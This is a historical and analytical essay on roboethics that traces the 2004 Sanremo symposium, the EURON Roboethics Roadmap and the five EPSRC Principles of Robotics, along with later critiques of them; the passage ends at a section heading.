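# Roboethics: from the 2004 Sanremo symposium to the EPSRC Principles of Robotics

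## What is roboethics, and what did the Sanremo symposium and the EURON roadmap produce?

Roboethics is the applied ethics of the people who design, manufacture and use robots. Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at Italy's National Research Council and then president of the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics) in Genoa, named the field and launched it at a symposium in Sanremo in January 2004. EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, then funded a survey of the moral problems that robots were likely to raise, which was published in 2006 as the EURON Roboethics Roadmap. In 2010 a separate British group drafted five rules, the Principles of Robotics. Both the roadmap and the principles place responsibility for what a robot does on human beings.

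### What "robot ethics" can mean

In *Roboetica*, a set of lecture slides, Veruggio (2015) defines roboethics as an applied ethics that develops "scientific/cultural/technical tools" that people of different social groups and beliefs can share. He dates this definition to 2002. The tools should encourage robotics to develop for the good of society and individuals, and help prevent its misuse against humankind. Someone who takes up roboethics on these terms therefore wants robotics to succeed.

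The phrase "robot ethics" is broader than "roboethics", and Veruggio's slides separate three meanings of it. Roboethics draws on moral philosophy to answer questions that progress in robotics raises about human dignity, the integrity of the person and fundamental rights. Machine ethics concerns the code of conduct that designers build into a robot's software so that the robot behaves acceptably when it acts on its own. "Robot's ethics" would be the morality of a robot that had a conscience, could choose its actions freely and could understand their consequences, but no such robot exists.

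Suppose a hospital robot gives a patient the wrong medicine. A roboethicist would ask whether the manufacturer tested the robot well enough and whether the hospital should have put it on the ward. A specialist in machine ethics would ask what rule or check the software should have contained. Blaming the robot itself would make sense only if it had a conscience, and such a robot is hypothetical.

Machine ethics is as old as roboethics. According to the philosopher David Gunkel in *The Rights of Machines*, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen introduced it in a 2004 conference paper. In their account, machine ethics studies how a machine's behaviour affects human users and other machines, while computer ethics studies what people do with computers.

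Veruggio used "roboethics" to mean the ethics of people. He argued in a magazine column, *Model behaviour*, that ethics needs a person who is free to act, and that a robot is not such a person. It is a tool, unaware of the choices its makers built into it, so the makers are responsible for what it does. Somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable behaviour before a programmer can write it into a machine, and Veruggio held that this decision belongs to roboethics. About five years after Sanremo, he and his colleague Fiorella Operto insisted in a long interview, *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, that roboethics was neither an "ethical chip" in the hardware nor "ethical behavior" in the software.

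### Why roboticists wanted it, and where the word came from

The motive for roboethics came from the history of nuclear physics and genetic engineering. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) wrote that researchers in both fields had faced the ethical consequences of their work only under the pressure of dramatic events, and that in many countries a shocked public had demanded that the applications be stopped or strictly controlled. There was already alarm about robots. Joseph Rotblat, the nuclear physicist and Nobel laureate, had warned of intelligent robots that copy themselves, and Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had written in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics was one of three technologies threatening to make humans an endangered species. But robotics had not yet had a disaster of its own, so roboticists could still consider the ethics of their work early.

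Veruggio promoted roboethics partly to protect robotics research. In the interview, he worried that false ideas about robots would breed suspicion and lead traditional cultures to obstruct advanced research. But he also wanted to steer the field. He argued that if roboticists abstained from ethics, the strongest would win by default, which in practice meant robotics would develop in the interests of multinational corporations.

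José María Galván, a theologian at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, and Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, preceded Veruggio with their joint work on what they called technoethics. Galván spoke about it at a 2001 workshop on humanoid robots at Waseda University in Tokyo. Dario made the practical argument that building robots to cooperate with people was a very different job from the robotics engineer's traditional one of building industrial machines for trained technical users. Both men later helped organise the Sanremo symposium.

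Sources give two dates for the origin of the word "roboethics". In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper of December 2006, Veruggio wrote that he coined it in 2002 and officially proposed it at Sanremo. The abstract of *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010) gives only the date of the first official use, 2004, and in the interview he said that the word did not exist before the symposium, not even on Google. These statements are consistent if he thought of the word in 2002 and first used it in public two years later. The 2002 date rests on his own recollection, so 2004 is safer to cite.

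### The symposium

The meeting took place on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Villa Nobel, the house where Alfred Nobel spent his last years, though some of Veruggio's papers give the date as "Jan/Feb. 2004". The closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), lists the organisers as the school, Dario's laboratory in Pisa and Galván's institute of theology. Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japanese humanoid robotics, led the Japanese delegation. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Sidney Perkowitz, author of *Digital People*, came from the United States. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling also attended and gave an interview that the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti (2004) recommended to its readers. Italy's president sent a telegram of support. Talks on the second day covered robots in medicine and in the care of disabled and elderly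 people.

The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui watched the roboticists debate for two days and sorted them by attitude. Some took no interest in ethics, regarding their work as strictly technical and seeing no social or moral responsibility in it. Others cared about short-term questions and called robots "good" or "bad" according to whether they respected social conventions, helped elderly people or helped to enforce the law. A third group thought about long-term questions such as the divide between rich and poor countries, and wondered whether the industrialised world should develop robotics differently so that the South could benefit.

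Later summaries omit two remarks from Veruggio's account of her findings. The first is that the short-term group's ideas of "good" and "bad" reflect the values of today's industrialised countries, and so are relative. The second is that even the long-term group never openly asked what robots are for, although the question was implicit in what they said. The scheme describes the people present and gives no numbers, so it cannot show how common each attitude was among roboticists in general.

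At the closing round table, Kazuo Tanie, president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE (the international body of electrical and electronics engineers), proposed that the society form a committee on roboethics. It set up a Technical Committee on Roboethics the same year, with Dario, Arkin and Tanie as members, and the committee held its own workshop in Barcelona in April 2005. Henrik Christensen, the coordinator of EURON, also proposed a workshop at the round table, which took place and led to the Roadmap.

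### How the Roadmap came about

EURON funded the project in 2005 under the name Roboethics Atelier. The organisers planned to hold the workshop in Rome that October, but it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. They chose participants for their earlier work on the subject, openness to other cultures and interest in applied ethics. They asked each participant for a major paper on their own specialism and shorter pieces on other topics, including some outside it. More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to the resulting document, which the Scuola di Robotica edited.

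Release 1.1 of the Roadmap is dated July 2006 and marked "restricted circulation", although later papers often date the Roadmap to 2007, as does Veruggio's own list of milestones. Veruggio presented the results at a conference in December 2006, and *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) introduced them to readers in information ethics the same month. In April 2007, *The Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio and Operto, 2007) presented the work again at a robotics conference workshop in Rome, and the workshop's website carried a Release 1.2. The 2007 date probably comes from there.

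EURON already had a general roadmap for robotics research covering the next 20 years. The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) covered only ten, because the state of the art did not allow reasonable inferences much beyond a decade. It dealt with the human ethics of robots' designers, manufacturers and users. Veruggio called it an "open work", a list of topics that parliaments, laboratories, industry, schools and the media could extend and correct.

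The contributors did not agree on what a robot is, and the editors recorded four views:

- Robots are only machines, however sophisticated. They will have no consciousness or free will, and no more autonomy than the designer gives them. Roboethics then resembles the professional ethics of any other branch of engineering.
- Robots have an ethical dimension in themselves. Galván held that technology is one of the ways in which humankind distinguishes itself from the animals, so a humanoid robot, like language, extends human powers and can serve charitable ends.
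- Robots can be moral agents without having minds. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that an artificial agent can do good or evil, and can be on the receiving end of either, whether or not it has feelings or free will.
- Robots are a new species in the making. J. Storrs Hall expected machines to surpass people morally as well as intellectually.

The Roadmap contains no vote or argument that settles whether robots should be viewed as machines. But its choice of subject follows that view in practice, since it assigns responsibility only to designers and users.

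### Eight areas of robotics

Most of the Roadmap's substance is in a long chapter that divides robotics into eight areas. The editors borrowed the divisions from EURON's research roadmap, with a few changes, and grouped robots that raise similar problems for society. For each area they listed benefits, problems and recommendations. The table gives a selection.

| Area | Benefits | Problems | Recommendations |
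|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Help with difficult tasks; independence in old age | Unpredictable behaviour; job losses; emotional attachment | Limits on autonomy; black-box recorders; serial numbers |
| Advanced production systems | Productivity; fewer dangerous jobs for people | Lost jobs | Welfare policies and retraining |
| Robot servants and intelligent homes | Quality of life; security | Privacy; addiction; liability | Privacy legislation; checks on the mental health of lonely users |
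| Network robotics | Teams that keep working after losing members | Hacking; dependence on complex systems; liability | New fault-tolerance standards |
| Outdoor robotics | Rescue, mining and exploration without human risk | Over-exploitation of the planet; conversion to weapons | Research on environmental impact |
| Health care and life quality | More precise surgery; better prostheses | Cost; breakdowns that could kill | A joint committee with bioethicists |
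| Military robotics | Fewer casualties in the army that has robots | Unpredictability; liability | Public debate; working groups on international rules |
| Education and entertainment | Teaching; help for autistic children | Children confusing the real and the artificial | Psychologists to monitor robot toys |

The entries are uneven in quality. Those on humanoids are the most concrete, and an engineer could act on them. They recommend that operators be able to restrict a robot's autonomy whenever its correct behaviour is not certain. They also recommend that each robot have a recorder like an aircraft's black box to log what it does, an identification number like a car's, and hardware or software keys to keep out people who want to misuse it. The health care entries are thinner. Nearly all the problems they list are technical, such as size, cost and reliability, and their only recommendations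 are a committee and high security and reliability. They mention neither the loneliness of a patient whom only a machine looks after nor informed consent, which an earlier chapter names among the principles to follow. Veruggio and Operto did raise the loss of human contact in the care of the elderly a few years later.

The question of who is liable for a robot's "misbehaviours or crimes" appears in almost the same words under homes, networks and the military. Machine learning makes it hard to answer, because a robot that learns from experience may do things that its designer could not foresee. The Roadmap's editors clearly saw this difficulty, but none of the recommendations in those three areas deals with liability. The black box and serial number proposed for humanoids would help an investigator find out what happened, but would not settle who should pay. This is a large gap, because the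 field's first premise, that humans answer for robots, does not specify which human a court should hold liable. Other scholars were working on the problem at the time. In *The Quest for Roboethics*, the information ethicist Rafael Capurro (2011) reprints the abstract of a 2006 paper by Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini on how the limits of prediction affect moral responsibility and legal liability for what learning robots do.

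### Military robotics in full

Veruggio considered some problems, including military robots, urgent enough to justify setting aside questions about robot minds, so the military entry is a fair test of the method. It begins with three kinds of technology. "Intelligent weapons" are traditional systems with added automation: autonomous tanks, smart bombs and missiles, unmanned aircraft, and self-steering torpedoes and submarines. "Robot soldiers" are humanoids that replace human soldiers one for one in city fighting, indoor security, patrol and surveillance. Their human shape would let an army use them without changing the surroundings or the rules of engagement. "Superhumans" are human soldiers with exoskeletons, artificial sensors and augmented reality, which give them more strength and endurance than any unaided human has.

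The editors then list four benefits: superior strength in operations, unemotional behaviour that is "potentially more ethical than humans", fewer deaths in the robotised army, and better performance by the enhanced soldier. They also list six problems. A robot may fail to cope with the disorder of a hostile setting. Machine learning makes its behaviour unpredictable. Liability for misbehaviour or crimes is unclear. People in mixed human-robot teams may suffer psychologically. It may be hard to tell humans from robots. Enhanced soldiers risk overstress and dehumanisation.

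The recommendations are to promote public debate on the problems facing democracies, encourage critical thinking among scientists in military programmes, and create working groups inside existing organisations on compliance with international regulations.

Almost every listed benefit of military robots goes to the side that owns them. In the introduction, Veruggio worried about the use of military robots against populations without the technology, but the six problems include neither that concern nor the question of whether a machine should ever decide to kill. The advice that operators should be able to limit a humanoid's autonomy is not repeated for military robots. The phrase about robots more ethical than humans is also odd in a document that leaves the ethics of robots aside.

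Veruggio's position later hardened. In the interview, he said a robot's "license to kill" was too grave a decision for any nation to make alone, and he asked for an international debate. In his 2015 slides, he put the question of whether a fully autonomous robot may kill before any discussion of when, how and where, and he answered no.

### Why the Roadmap contains no rules

Veruggio and his colleagues declined to write a declaration of principles because, they said, the Genoa workshop was not an institutional committee of scientists and experts with a right to issue one. In his magazine column, written while the South Korean government was drafting an ethical charter for robots, Veruggio added that a charter should contain answers, while roboethics was still "identifying the real questions". He also thought that guidelines had to come from discussion across disciplines, cultures and religions,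 because people differ over basic matters such as privacy, implants and what counts as human life.

The refusal was limited, since the Roadmap does list 13 principles "to be followed in Roboethics", among them human dignity, informed consent, privacy, the sharing of benefits and responsibility towards the biosphere. It also advises professionals to apply the precautionary principle, under which they should act against a threat of harm to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect. None of this was specific to robots, and Operto explained in the interview that roboethics takes its principles from existing applied ethics. The Roadmap gives no rule for choosing between these principles when they conflict, as they would if a care robot had to record its user's movements to be safe.

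The closing recommendations are therefore about institutions. The editors wanted the European Group on Ethics to take up roboethics. They also wanted a roboethics community modelled on bioethics committees, a special interest group within EURON, and more public discussion.

### Robot minds and robot rights

The Roadmap only hinted at consciousness, free will and emotions in robots, and did not examine whether people would owe robots respect or rights. Veruggio considered such questions premature given the Roadmap's ten-year horizon. He also claimed that the premises for building an artificial ethics into robots will be missing unless roboethics first takes root in society.

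The philosopher Peter Asaro did not accept this division of labour. Writing in the same journal issue as Veruggio and Operto's 2006 article, he distinguished three kinds of robot ethics: the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. In the abstract that Capurro reprints, Asaro argued that the best approach addresses all three together. Robots belong to systems of people and machines, and they might move gradually from amoral tools towards moral agents, so a sharp line between the designer's ethics and the robot's would be hard to maintain. He also had the practical aim of preventing robots from doing harm and people from unjustly escaping responsibility. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), a survey of the literature on moral consideration for artificial beings, likewise records that Veruggio's roadmap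 left such beings out, and it notes a similar exclusion in early machine ethics.

Gunkel has developed the argument about rights furthest, using robots that care for patients as the main example. Gunkel observes that researchers ask what care robots may do to people but seldom what people might owe to care robots. The usual justification is that a machine is a mere instrument without consciousness. But philosophers and scientists have no agreed definition of consciousness and no sure way to detect it in any being other than themselves, and in the past people used the standard of the "human" to exclude slaves, women and foreigners.

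Veruggio did not name these critics, but he answered their kind of argument in the interview. "Before discussing robot's rights, we have to ensure human rights" for everyone on earth, he said. He also thought that much of the debate came from confusion over words. People say that a robot has intelligence or emotion, then reason as if those words meant the same thing as they do for humans, which is like concluding that something is a dog because it has four legs. He proposed marking the machine version with a star, so that a robot would have intelligence*. He said that a robot displaying an emotion is using emotional language to deal with a person, and only the person feels something.

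A small project with a ten-year horizon could reasonably prioritize weapons and surgery over robot rights without a theory of mind. The star usefully labels the difference between human and machine, but it does not prove that the difference will last. Veruggio's stronger claim, that robots lack the free will that ethics requires, relied on Galván's view that free will transcends space and time, so no machine can imitate it. Few people who reject the theology will find that convincing, and Gunkel's doubts about detecting minds count against a confident denial as much as a confident affirmation.

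Asaro's objection is harder to postpone because it applies to the robots of 2006. The Roadmap recommends limiting the autonomy of humanoids when their behaviour is uncertain. To do this for any robot, somebody has to decide which actions it may take by itself and program that decision into it, which already involves machine ethics.

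## What do the five Principles of Robotics say, and why were they written that way?

Veruggio and his colleagues declined to write rules for robotics because nobody had given them the authority. In September 2010 a British group wrote five rules, the Principles of Robotics, without having been asked to produce a document. Like the Roadmap, the Principles concern the duties of people. But they give instructions and treat it as settled that robots are tools, while the Roadmap lists problems and records disagreements.

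### The retreat in the New Forest

The EPSRC, which funds engineering and physical sciences, and the AHRC, which funds arts and humanities, convened the meeting in a hotel in the south of England. In *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, a blog post from the hotel, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2010) counted about 25 people. Most worked on robotics and artificial intelligence, and the rest came from psychology, law, ethics, philosophy, cultural studies, performance and art history. He traced the meeting to a discussion at the EPSRC's Societal Issues Panel in November 2009. According to an impact case submitted to the REF, the UK's periodic assessment of university research, Winfield had presented his projects on robots and society to the panel and was then asked to co-organise the meeting.

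A timeline from RCUK (2013), the research councils' joint body, describes the purpose as getting researchers to think more broadly about the ethical and social effects of their work. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part, gave a more political account in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). She wrote that the group had little guidance and did not have to produce anything, but the academics wanted something to show for their time, so they spent much of the last day on the Principles. According to Bryson, officials feared that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and told the group that this would be a severe threat to the economy. The officials also wanted to draw media attention away from certain people who had been promoting fear of robots.

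Bryson wrote this more than five years later, but says the other authors she asked agreed with her reconstruction. Evidence from the week of the retreat also supports the part about food. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, the lawyer Lilian Edwards (2010) warned of a panic like those over GM crops, the MMR vaccine and stem cell surgery. Only Bryson's account supports the claims about the economy and about particular critics.

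The Principles were therefore meant partly to reassure people. When a reader asked Edwards why existing law was not enough, she answered that the rules were meant as a blueprint for designers and users "and above all, to reassure the public". But the officials did not dictate the content. Bryson recalled that the participants themselves insisted that robots are not responsible parties and that users should not be deceived about them, although they knew this would anger some of their colleagues.

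Fourteen people put their names to the principles. Nine worked in computing, engineering or robotics, including Winfield, Bryson and Geoff Pegman of the company RU Robotics. The others were Edwards, the philosopher Tom Sorell, the media scholar Sarah Kember, Mick Wallis from a school of performance, and Vivienne Parry, who chaired the meeting. None of the fourteen listed an affiliation with a hospital, a consumer group or the armed forces, although the rules deal with patients, consumers and weapons.

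### Correcting Asimov

In Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942), robots must follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

*Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017), the formal publication of the text, argues that Asimov's laws would not work because a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm, or understand every order, when even people get confused about instructions. The laws are also easy to evade, as Asimov's own stories show. The paper gives most weight to a third objection, that the laws treat robots as if they were people, while any real law must apply to the humans who design and use them. Edwards made the same point the day after Winfield's post,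 arguing that robots cannot reason about commands in ordinary language but the people who design, buy and operate them can. She credited Winfield with the idea that the group needed laws for roboticists.

Robin Murphy and David Woods had already proposed a rule for people rather than robots in 2009. The first of their three laws, which appear in Robohub's list of robot ethics codes, forbids a human to deploy a robot unless people and machine together meet the highest legal and professional standards. Their other two laws still tell the robot what to do, whereas none of the British group's principles are addressed to robots.

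Edwards scribbled the first draft, of three laws, on the back of an envelope. A small group that included Winfield and Bryson then added rules on transparency and on attributing responsibility. This fits the later account by Bryson, in which the first three Principles correct Asimov's laws one by one:

- Asimov forbade robots to kill. Only a responsible party can be said to kill, so the first Principle tells people not to make robots for killing.
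- Asimov required obedience, but even obeying implies moral agency. The second Principle treats robots as ordinary technology that must conform to ordinary law.
- Asimov's robots protected themselves, but a real robot has no self. The third Principle protects people from badly made robots.

The Principles begin with weapons, though they were meant largely for robots in homes and hospitals, because they are derived from Asimov's laws. Part of Asimov's first law requires robots to help people in danger, but none of the Principles requires designers to build robots that do this.

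### The two versions

Edwards had expected the EPSRC to promote both her "legalese" and a simpler text for the public, with a commentary. The published document contains all three. The table paraphrases both versions of each rule.

| | Semi-legal version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots are multi-use tools. People should not design them solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except for national security. | No robots designed as weapons, except for national security. |
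| 2 | Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Design and operation should comply, as far as is practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy. | Design and operation should comply with existing law, including privacy. |
| 3 | Robots are products. The design process should assure their safety and security. | Robots should be safe and secure, like other products. |
| 4 | Robots are manufactured artefacts. Their design should not deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent. | Nobody should exploit vulnerable users through the illusion of emotions and intent. |
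| 5 | Each robot should have an identified person with legal responsibility for it. | Anyone should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot. |

Neither version is law. Boden and colleagues called the rules a "living document" meant to inform debate. Some rules also differ in substance between the versions, most of all those on legal compliance and deception.

### Weapons

Guns and knives can harm people, but farmers also use guns to shoot vermin, and people use knives to spread butter. Most societies control such tools without banning them, and Boden and colleagues reasoned about robots in the same way. Their rule concerns what a robot is designed to do, so a designer does not break it if a buyer attacks someone with a cleaning robot, but a company does if it builds an armed robot for private guards. Boden and colleagues acknowledged that the rule would limit the market for robots,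 but thought it essential if people were to accept robots as safe in civil society.

Edwards's envelope draft already included the exception for national security. Bryson wrote that most of those present had pacifist wishes, but armies were already using robots as weapons. The group was persuaded that opening with a principle known to be false would reduce its influence. When a reader objected that "national security" can mean anything, Winfield (2011), in *Revisiting Asimov*, replied that this was the part he was least happy with. He called it a "pragmatic compromise" so that roboticists with military projects might accept the Principles as a whole instead of rejecting them from the outset.

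Edwards's draft had also mentioned only killing and had not specified humans. One of her readers pointed out that this wording would prohibit automated abattoirs. The published rule covers harming as well as killing, but applies only to humans. No source records whether the comment prompted the change.

### Responsibility and privacy

Edwards's draft of the second rule began by making humans responsible for the actions of robots. The final wording calls humans "responsible agents", meaning beings who can be held morally or legally answerable for what they do. That wording alone doesn't make them answerable for what robots do, but the commentary restores the stronger claim by stating that one or more humans are always responsible if a robot breaks the law. They may be users or owners as well as manufacturers, because users can make robots do things that designers did not foresee. For instance,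 a parent who buys a robot to play with a child may have to supervise the child.

The rule demands legal compliance even though hardly anyone sets out to build a robot that breaks the law. Boden and colleagues argued that designers are not lawyers and need reminding that a robot built to do its task as well as possible may conflict with people's rights. The rule mentions privacy because privacy is especially difficult. Bryson explained that a robot at home has access to the family's conversations and routines, and that the family may come to treat it as a pet and forget how easily it can pass information to the outside world.

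The phrase "as far as is practicable" also comes from the envelope draft, and the commentary does not explain it. It fits the authors' view that designers must balance a robot's usefulness against rights, but it also gives designers an excuse not to comply. The plain version is stricter about the law because it omits the phrase, but it protects less because it also omits fundamental rights.

The drafters deliberately left machine ethics aside. Michael Anderson, a founder of the field, commented on Winfield's post from the retreat with a link to a video about an ethical robot. Winfield replied that programming robots to behave ethically would take years of research, and that guidelines for people were more pressing. A reader thought autonomous robots would need built-in moral standards, and Winfield answered that safety is different from ethics. Engineers know reasonably well how to make machines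 safe through good design, standards and testing. People expect a pet to be safe without expecting moral judgments from it. Asaro's objection still applies, since setting a safety limit is partly a moral decision.

### Safety and the deleted clause

The rule on safety is the most conventional. Household appliances and toys already have to meet standards and pass tests, and Boden and colleagues wanted the robotics industry to adopt or develop similar standards and tests as soon as possible, including some for protection against hackers. Bryson saw the word "products" in the rule as a defence against manufacturers who might try to avoid liability by claiming that robots are unique. She thought the maker of a robot should be responsible for it in the same way as the maker of a car or a power tool.

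The draft had also said that a robot might have "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity". The group deleted this remnant of Asimov's third law. The commentary gives the example of an owner who protects a robot from thieves or vandals with built-in taser shocks. Under existing law, the question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without reasonable excuse. The group went further and said a robot should never be armed to protect itself.

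### Deception

The drafters spent a long time on the wording of the fourth rule and called it the hardest to express clearly. They did not want to ban robots that seem alive, because a robot toy can comfort someone who cannot keep a pet. But they worried that once the person was attached to the robot, a manufacturer could claim that it has needs or desires and charge the owner or the family for meeting them.

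Boden and colleagues allowed the illusion but wanted owners, and other people who deal with a robot, to have some way of learning what it is and perhaps what its makers built it for. In the commentary, they suggest a visible bar code or a public database, and admit that putting the rule into practice needs more thought. The requirement that a robot's machine nature be transparent appears only in the semi-legal version. A manufacturer who read only the plain version would learn not to exploit vulnerable people, but not that customers must be able to look the robot up.

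The word "vulnerable" reflects a concern that Winfield described in reply to a reader of the 2011 post, who had remarked that some owners, of robot pets for example, might not want transparency. Winfield agreed that some people want the greatest possible illusion, but said the group was more concerned about children and people with cognitive impairments, who may be less able to tell a robot from a real animal or person. Bryson saw a wider danger. She said the academics agreed almost unanimously that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma, which governments and corporations could use to make a robot appear responsible for human lives.

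### The register

The Roadmap had assigned responsibility to humans without settling which human should answer for a given robot. The fifth Principle deals with part of this problem. In Britain a national agency, the DVLA, records a registered keeper for every car, while dog and cat owners do not have to register. Boden and colleagues preferred the car as a model because people harmed by a robot may want compensation as well as an end to the harm.

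The Principles of Robotics suggested two ways to identify who is responsible for a robot. One was a licence and register, either for all robots or only for those without an obvious owner, such as a robot that roams outside a house or works in a school. The other was a searchable online licence for each robot, naming the manufacturer and the person who acquired it. The online licence could also describe what the robot does, which would help meet the rule on deception.

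The register gives people a named person to approach if a robot fails, but the Principles of Robotics leave it to the courts to decide who should finally pay. If a robot failed partly through bad design and partly through the user's modifications, the designer and the user could still share the blame, and existing law would divide liability between them.

### The five rules applied to a care robot

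Suppose a care company puts a robot in the flat of an 84-year-old woman whose memory is failing. It records her day and night, sends the data to a hospital, and greets her each morning as if it were fond of her.

The rule on privacy matters more than the rule on weapons, which causes no difficulty. The commentary discusses a care robot that collects information about a woman around the clock. The designer has to weigh the medical benefit against her privacy and her right to control her own life, including her right to refuse treatment. The company should keep the data only for a limited time, and an off-switch would help. But the Principles do not settle whether a relative may overrule her if she switches the robot off and then forgets why.

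Under the rule on safety, the manufacturer should test that the robot will not knock her over and that outsiders cannot access the recordings. The robot may not give a burglar an electric shock. Under the rule on deception, the robot may seem affectionate, but the company may not have it say it is lonely and beg for a paid upgrade. She or her daughter must be able to find out that it is a machine and, ideally, that it was made to collect medical data. If she forgets this, she depends on her daughter to protect her. Finally, the register might name the care company. If the recordings leaked because the company had changed the manufacturer's settings, the daughter would know whom to approach first, though a court could still divide the blame.

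### Seven messages for roboticists

The group added seven messages to the research community. Robots can do immense good, and researchers should develop them responsibly. Bad practice by some hurts everyone in the field. Addressing the public's concerns helps research advance. Roboticists should show that they are committed to the best standards, and work with experts in social science, law, philosophy and the arts. They should consider whether there are limits to openness: the group favoured open-source software, but worried about robots in the hands of "script kiddies", amateur hackers who run other people's code. They should contact journalists who publish errors. These messages support Bryson's account of the mood at the retreat, since the commentary warns that roboticists could end up like GM scientists, whose statements in the press no longer have any influence.

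In May 2011 Winfield called the Principles a first draft and their wording a "negotiated compromise". The group had circulated them in Britain in February and presented them at the European Robotics Forum in Sweden in April. The EPSRC was collecting comments at the time, but these seem to have changed little, since the 2017 paper reprints the rules in almost the same words.

### Did the Principles descend from roboethics?

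Veruggio and the British drafters both addressed humans instead of robots, and both feared that robotics would face the same public backlash as genetic engineering. But there is little evidence that one effort grew out of the other.

The 2017 paper cites neither the Sanremo symposium nor the Roadmap. This proves little, because it has only six references, and the only earlier work on robot ethics among them is the group's own. The Roadmap's bibliography names none of the 14 British authors. Neither does the Scuola di Robotica's closing report on Sanremo, though it mentions only some of the speakers. One of the 14, Darwin Caldwell, worked at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, the city where the Roadmap's contributors had met, but no source connects him with them.

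Two of the 14 authors, Blay Whitby and Kerstin Dautenhahn, already had papers in the proceedings of a symposium at the 2005 convention of AISB, the UK's society for artificial intelligence. Whitby's was on ethical issues in human-robot interaction. The same volume lists a paper co-written by Kazuo Tanie, who had proposed the IEEE's roboethics committee at Sanremo. The British and Sanremo groups therefore overlapped at least once, although this does not show that anyone discussed Veruggio's project.

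Winfield knew of roboethics by 2011, when he called the British project an "initiative in roboethics" in a post. His *New Scientist* article about the project also had the word in its title. In *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance* (2016), his evidence to Parliament, he described the Roadmap as the first European work to set out ethical considerations for robotics, and put the Principles next. He listed them chronologically and did not say that the Principles drew on the Roadmap. The source the drafters acknowledged, in 2010 and afterwards, was Asimov.

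## What have critics objected to in the Principles, and do the objections hold?

The AI society AISB held a workshop on the Principles in Sheffield on 4 April 2016, five years after they went online. Tony Prescott of the University of Sheffield chaired it, and Winfield and Bryson, who had helped write the Principles, helped to organise it. The organisers asked contributors to assess the Principles for validity, sufficiency and utility. The Principles are valid if their statements about robots are true, for instance that robots are tools and products. They are sufficient if their rules cover every important issue. They have utility if developers, users and lawmakers can apply the rules without being hindered by vague wording and exceptions.

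The organisers accepted all 14 commentaries they received. The workshop then voted on 14 proposed amendments, additions and reflections. Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical principles of robotics*, their editorial for the journal issue that collected the papers, that nine passed. But they list only seven majorities, six of at least 67% and one of 53%, so the safest claim is that at least half passed. The percentages would all fit a room of 15 voters, so the votes may represent a small group. The workshop agreed unanimously that the Principles should be amended "through a thorough and inclusive process".

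Bryson accepted that there should be a way to update the document, but thought policies work only if they are hard to change. She thought a replacement should take the government and the experts at least as much effort as the original had.

### Tools, or "just tools"

The first Principle calls robots "multi-use tools", and the commentary on the second calls them "just tools". Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, accepted the first description but rejected the second, because "just" turns a description of most present-day robots into a claim about what any robot must be. It rules out the possibility that a robot might also be something else, such as a companion with whom a person has an emotional bond. Prescott also objected to the commentary's contrast between a robot's apparent intelligence and real intelligence. Scientists still disagree about what emotion and intelligence are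 in humans, so nobody can assume that machines will never have them.

Prescott then separated what robots are from how people see them, which gives four combinations, each with its own ethical problems.

| | People see robots as just tools | People see robots as having psychological capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are just tools | Makers and users are responsible; deceptive design may mislead people | People may value their relationships with robots, or believe that robots suffer when they do not |
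| Robots have some psychological capacities | People may mistreat robots that can suffer, or build them without realising it | People must live alongside a new kind of being |

According to Prescott, the Principles cover only the case where robots are tools and people see them as tools. By 2016, people already saw some robots as more than tools. Owners in Japan had mourned their Aibo robot dogs, and a crude animation on a Tamagotchi had been enough to make people want to look after it. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. The viewers described the shapes as characters with motives, even though the film did not disguise them as anything else.

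More recent evidence suggests that people's attitudes depend partly on the product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets (2026)*, a review, describes research in which users of the companion chatbot Replika felt closer to it than to anybody except a close family member, whereas users of ChatGPT, a general assistant, ranked it below all their human relationships. People who seek out a companion app may already differ from other users, but Replika's users plainly do not see it as "just" a tool.

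The bottom row is more speculative. Prescott cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that people might unknowingly build machines that suffer. Prescott thought this unlikely in the near term, but wanted ethicists to ask how anyone would find out if it happened.

Bryson replied that the Principles advise people on what to make and do not try to determine what is possible. She argued that people own robots, and owning a person is wrong, so nobody should make a robot that is a person. More generally, nobody should make and sell a machine to which people would have moral duties. Giving a robot the capacity to suffer would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes.

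This answers the bottom row well, because it turns "robots are tools" into an instruction to keep them that way. But the published rules contain no such instruction, so Prescott's criticism of the text holds. Bryson's ban would also be hard to apply in the case that worried Metzinger, where the makers do not know what they have made. Prescott pointed out that Bryson had suggested in 2009 that existing robots might meet some common criteria for simple consciousness. She later argued that consciousness alone may not create duties towards a robot. If so, a manufacturer would need to know which capacities do create them, and the Principles do not list any.

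Prescott disclosed that he was a director of Consequential Robotics, a company developing companion and assistive robots, so he had a commercial interest in how people regard robot companions. Anyone can still check his point about the wording.

### Law and ethics in the same rule

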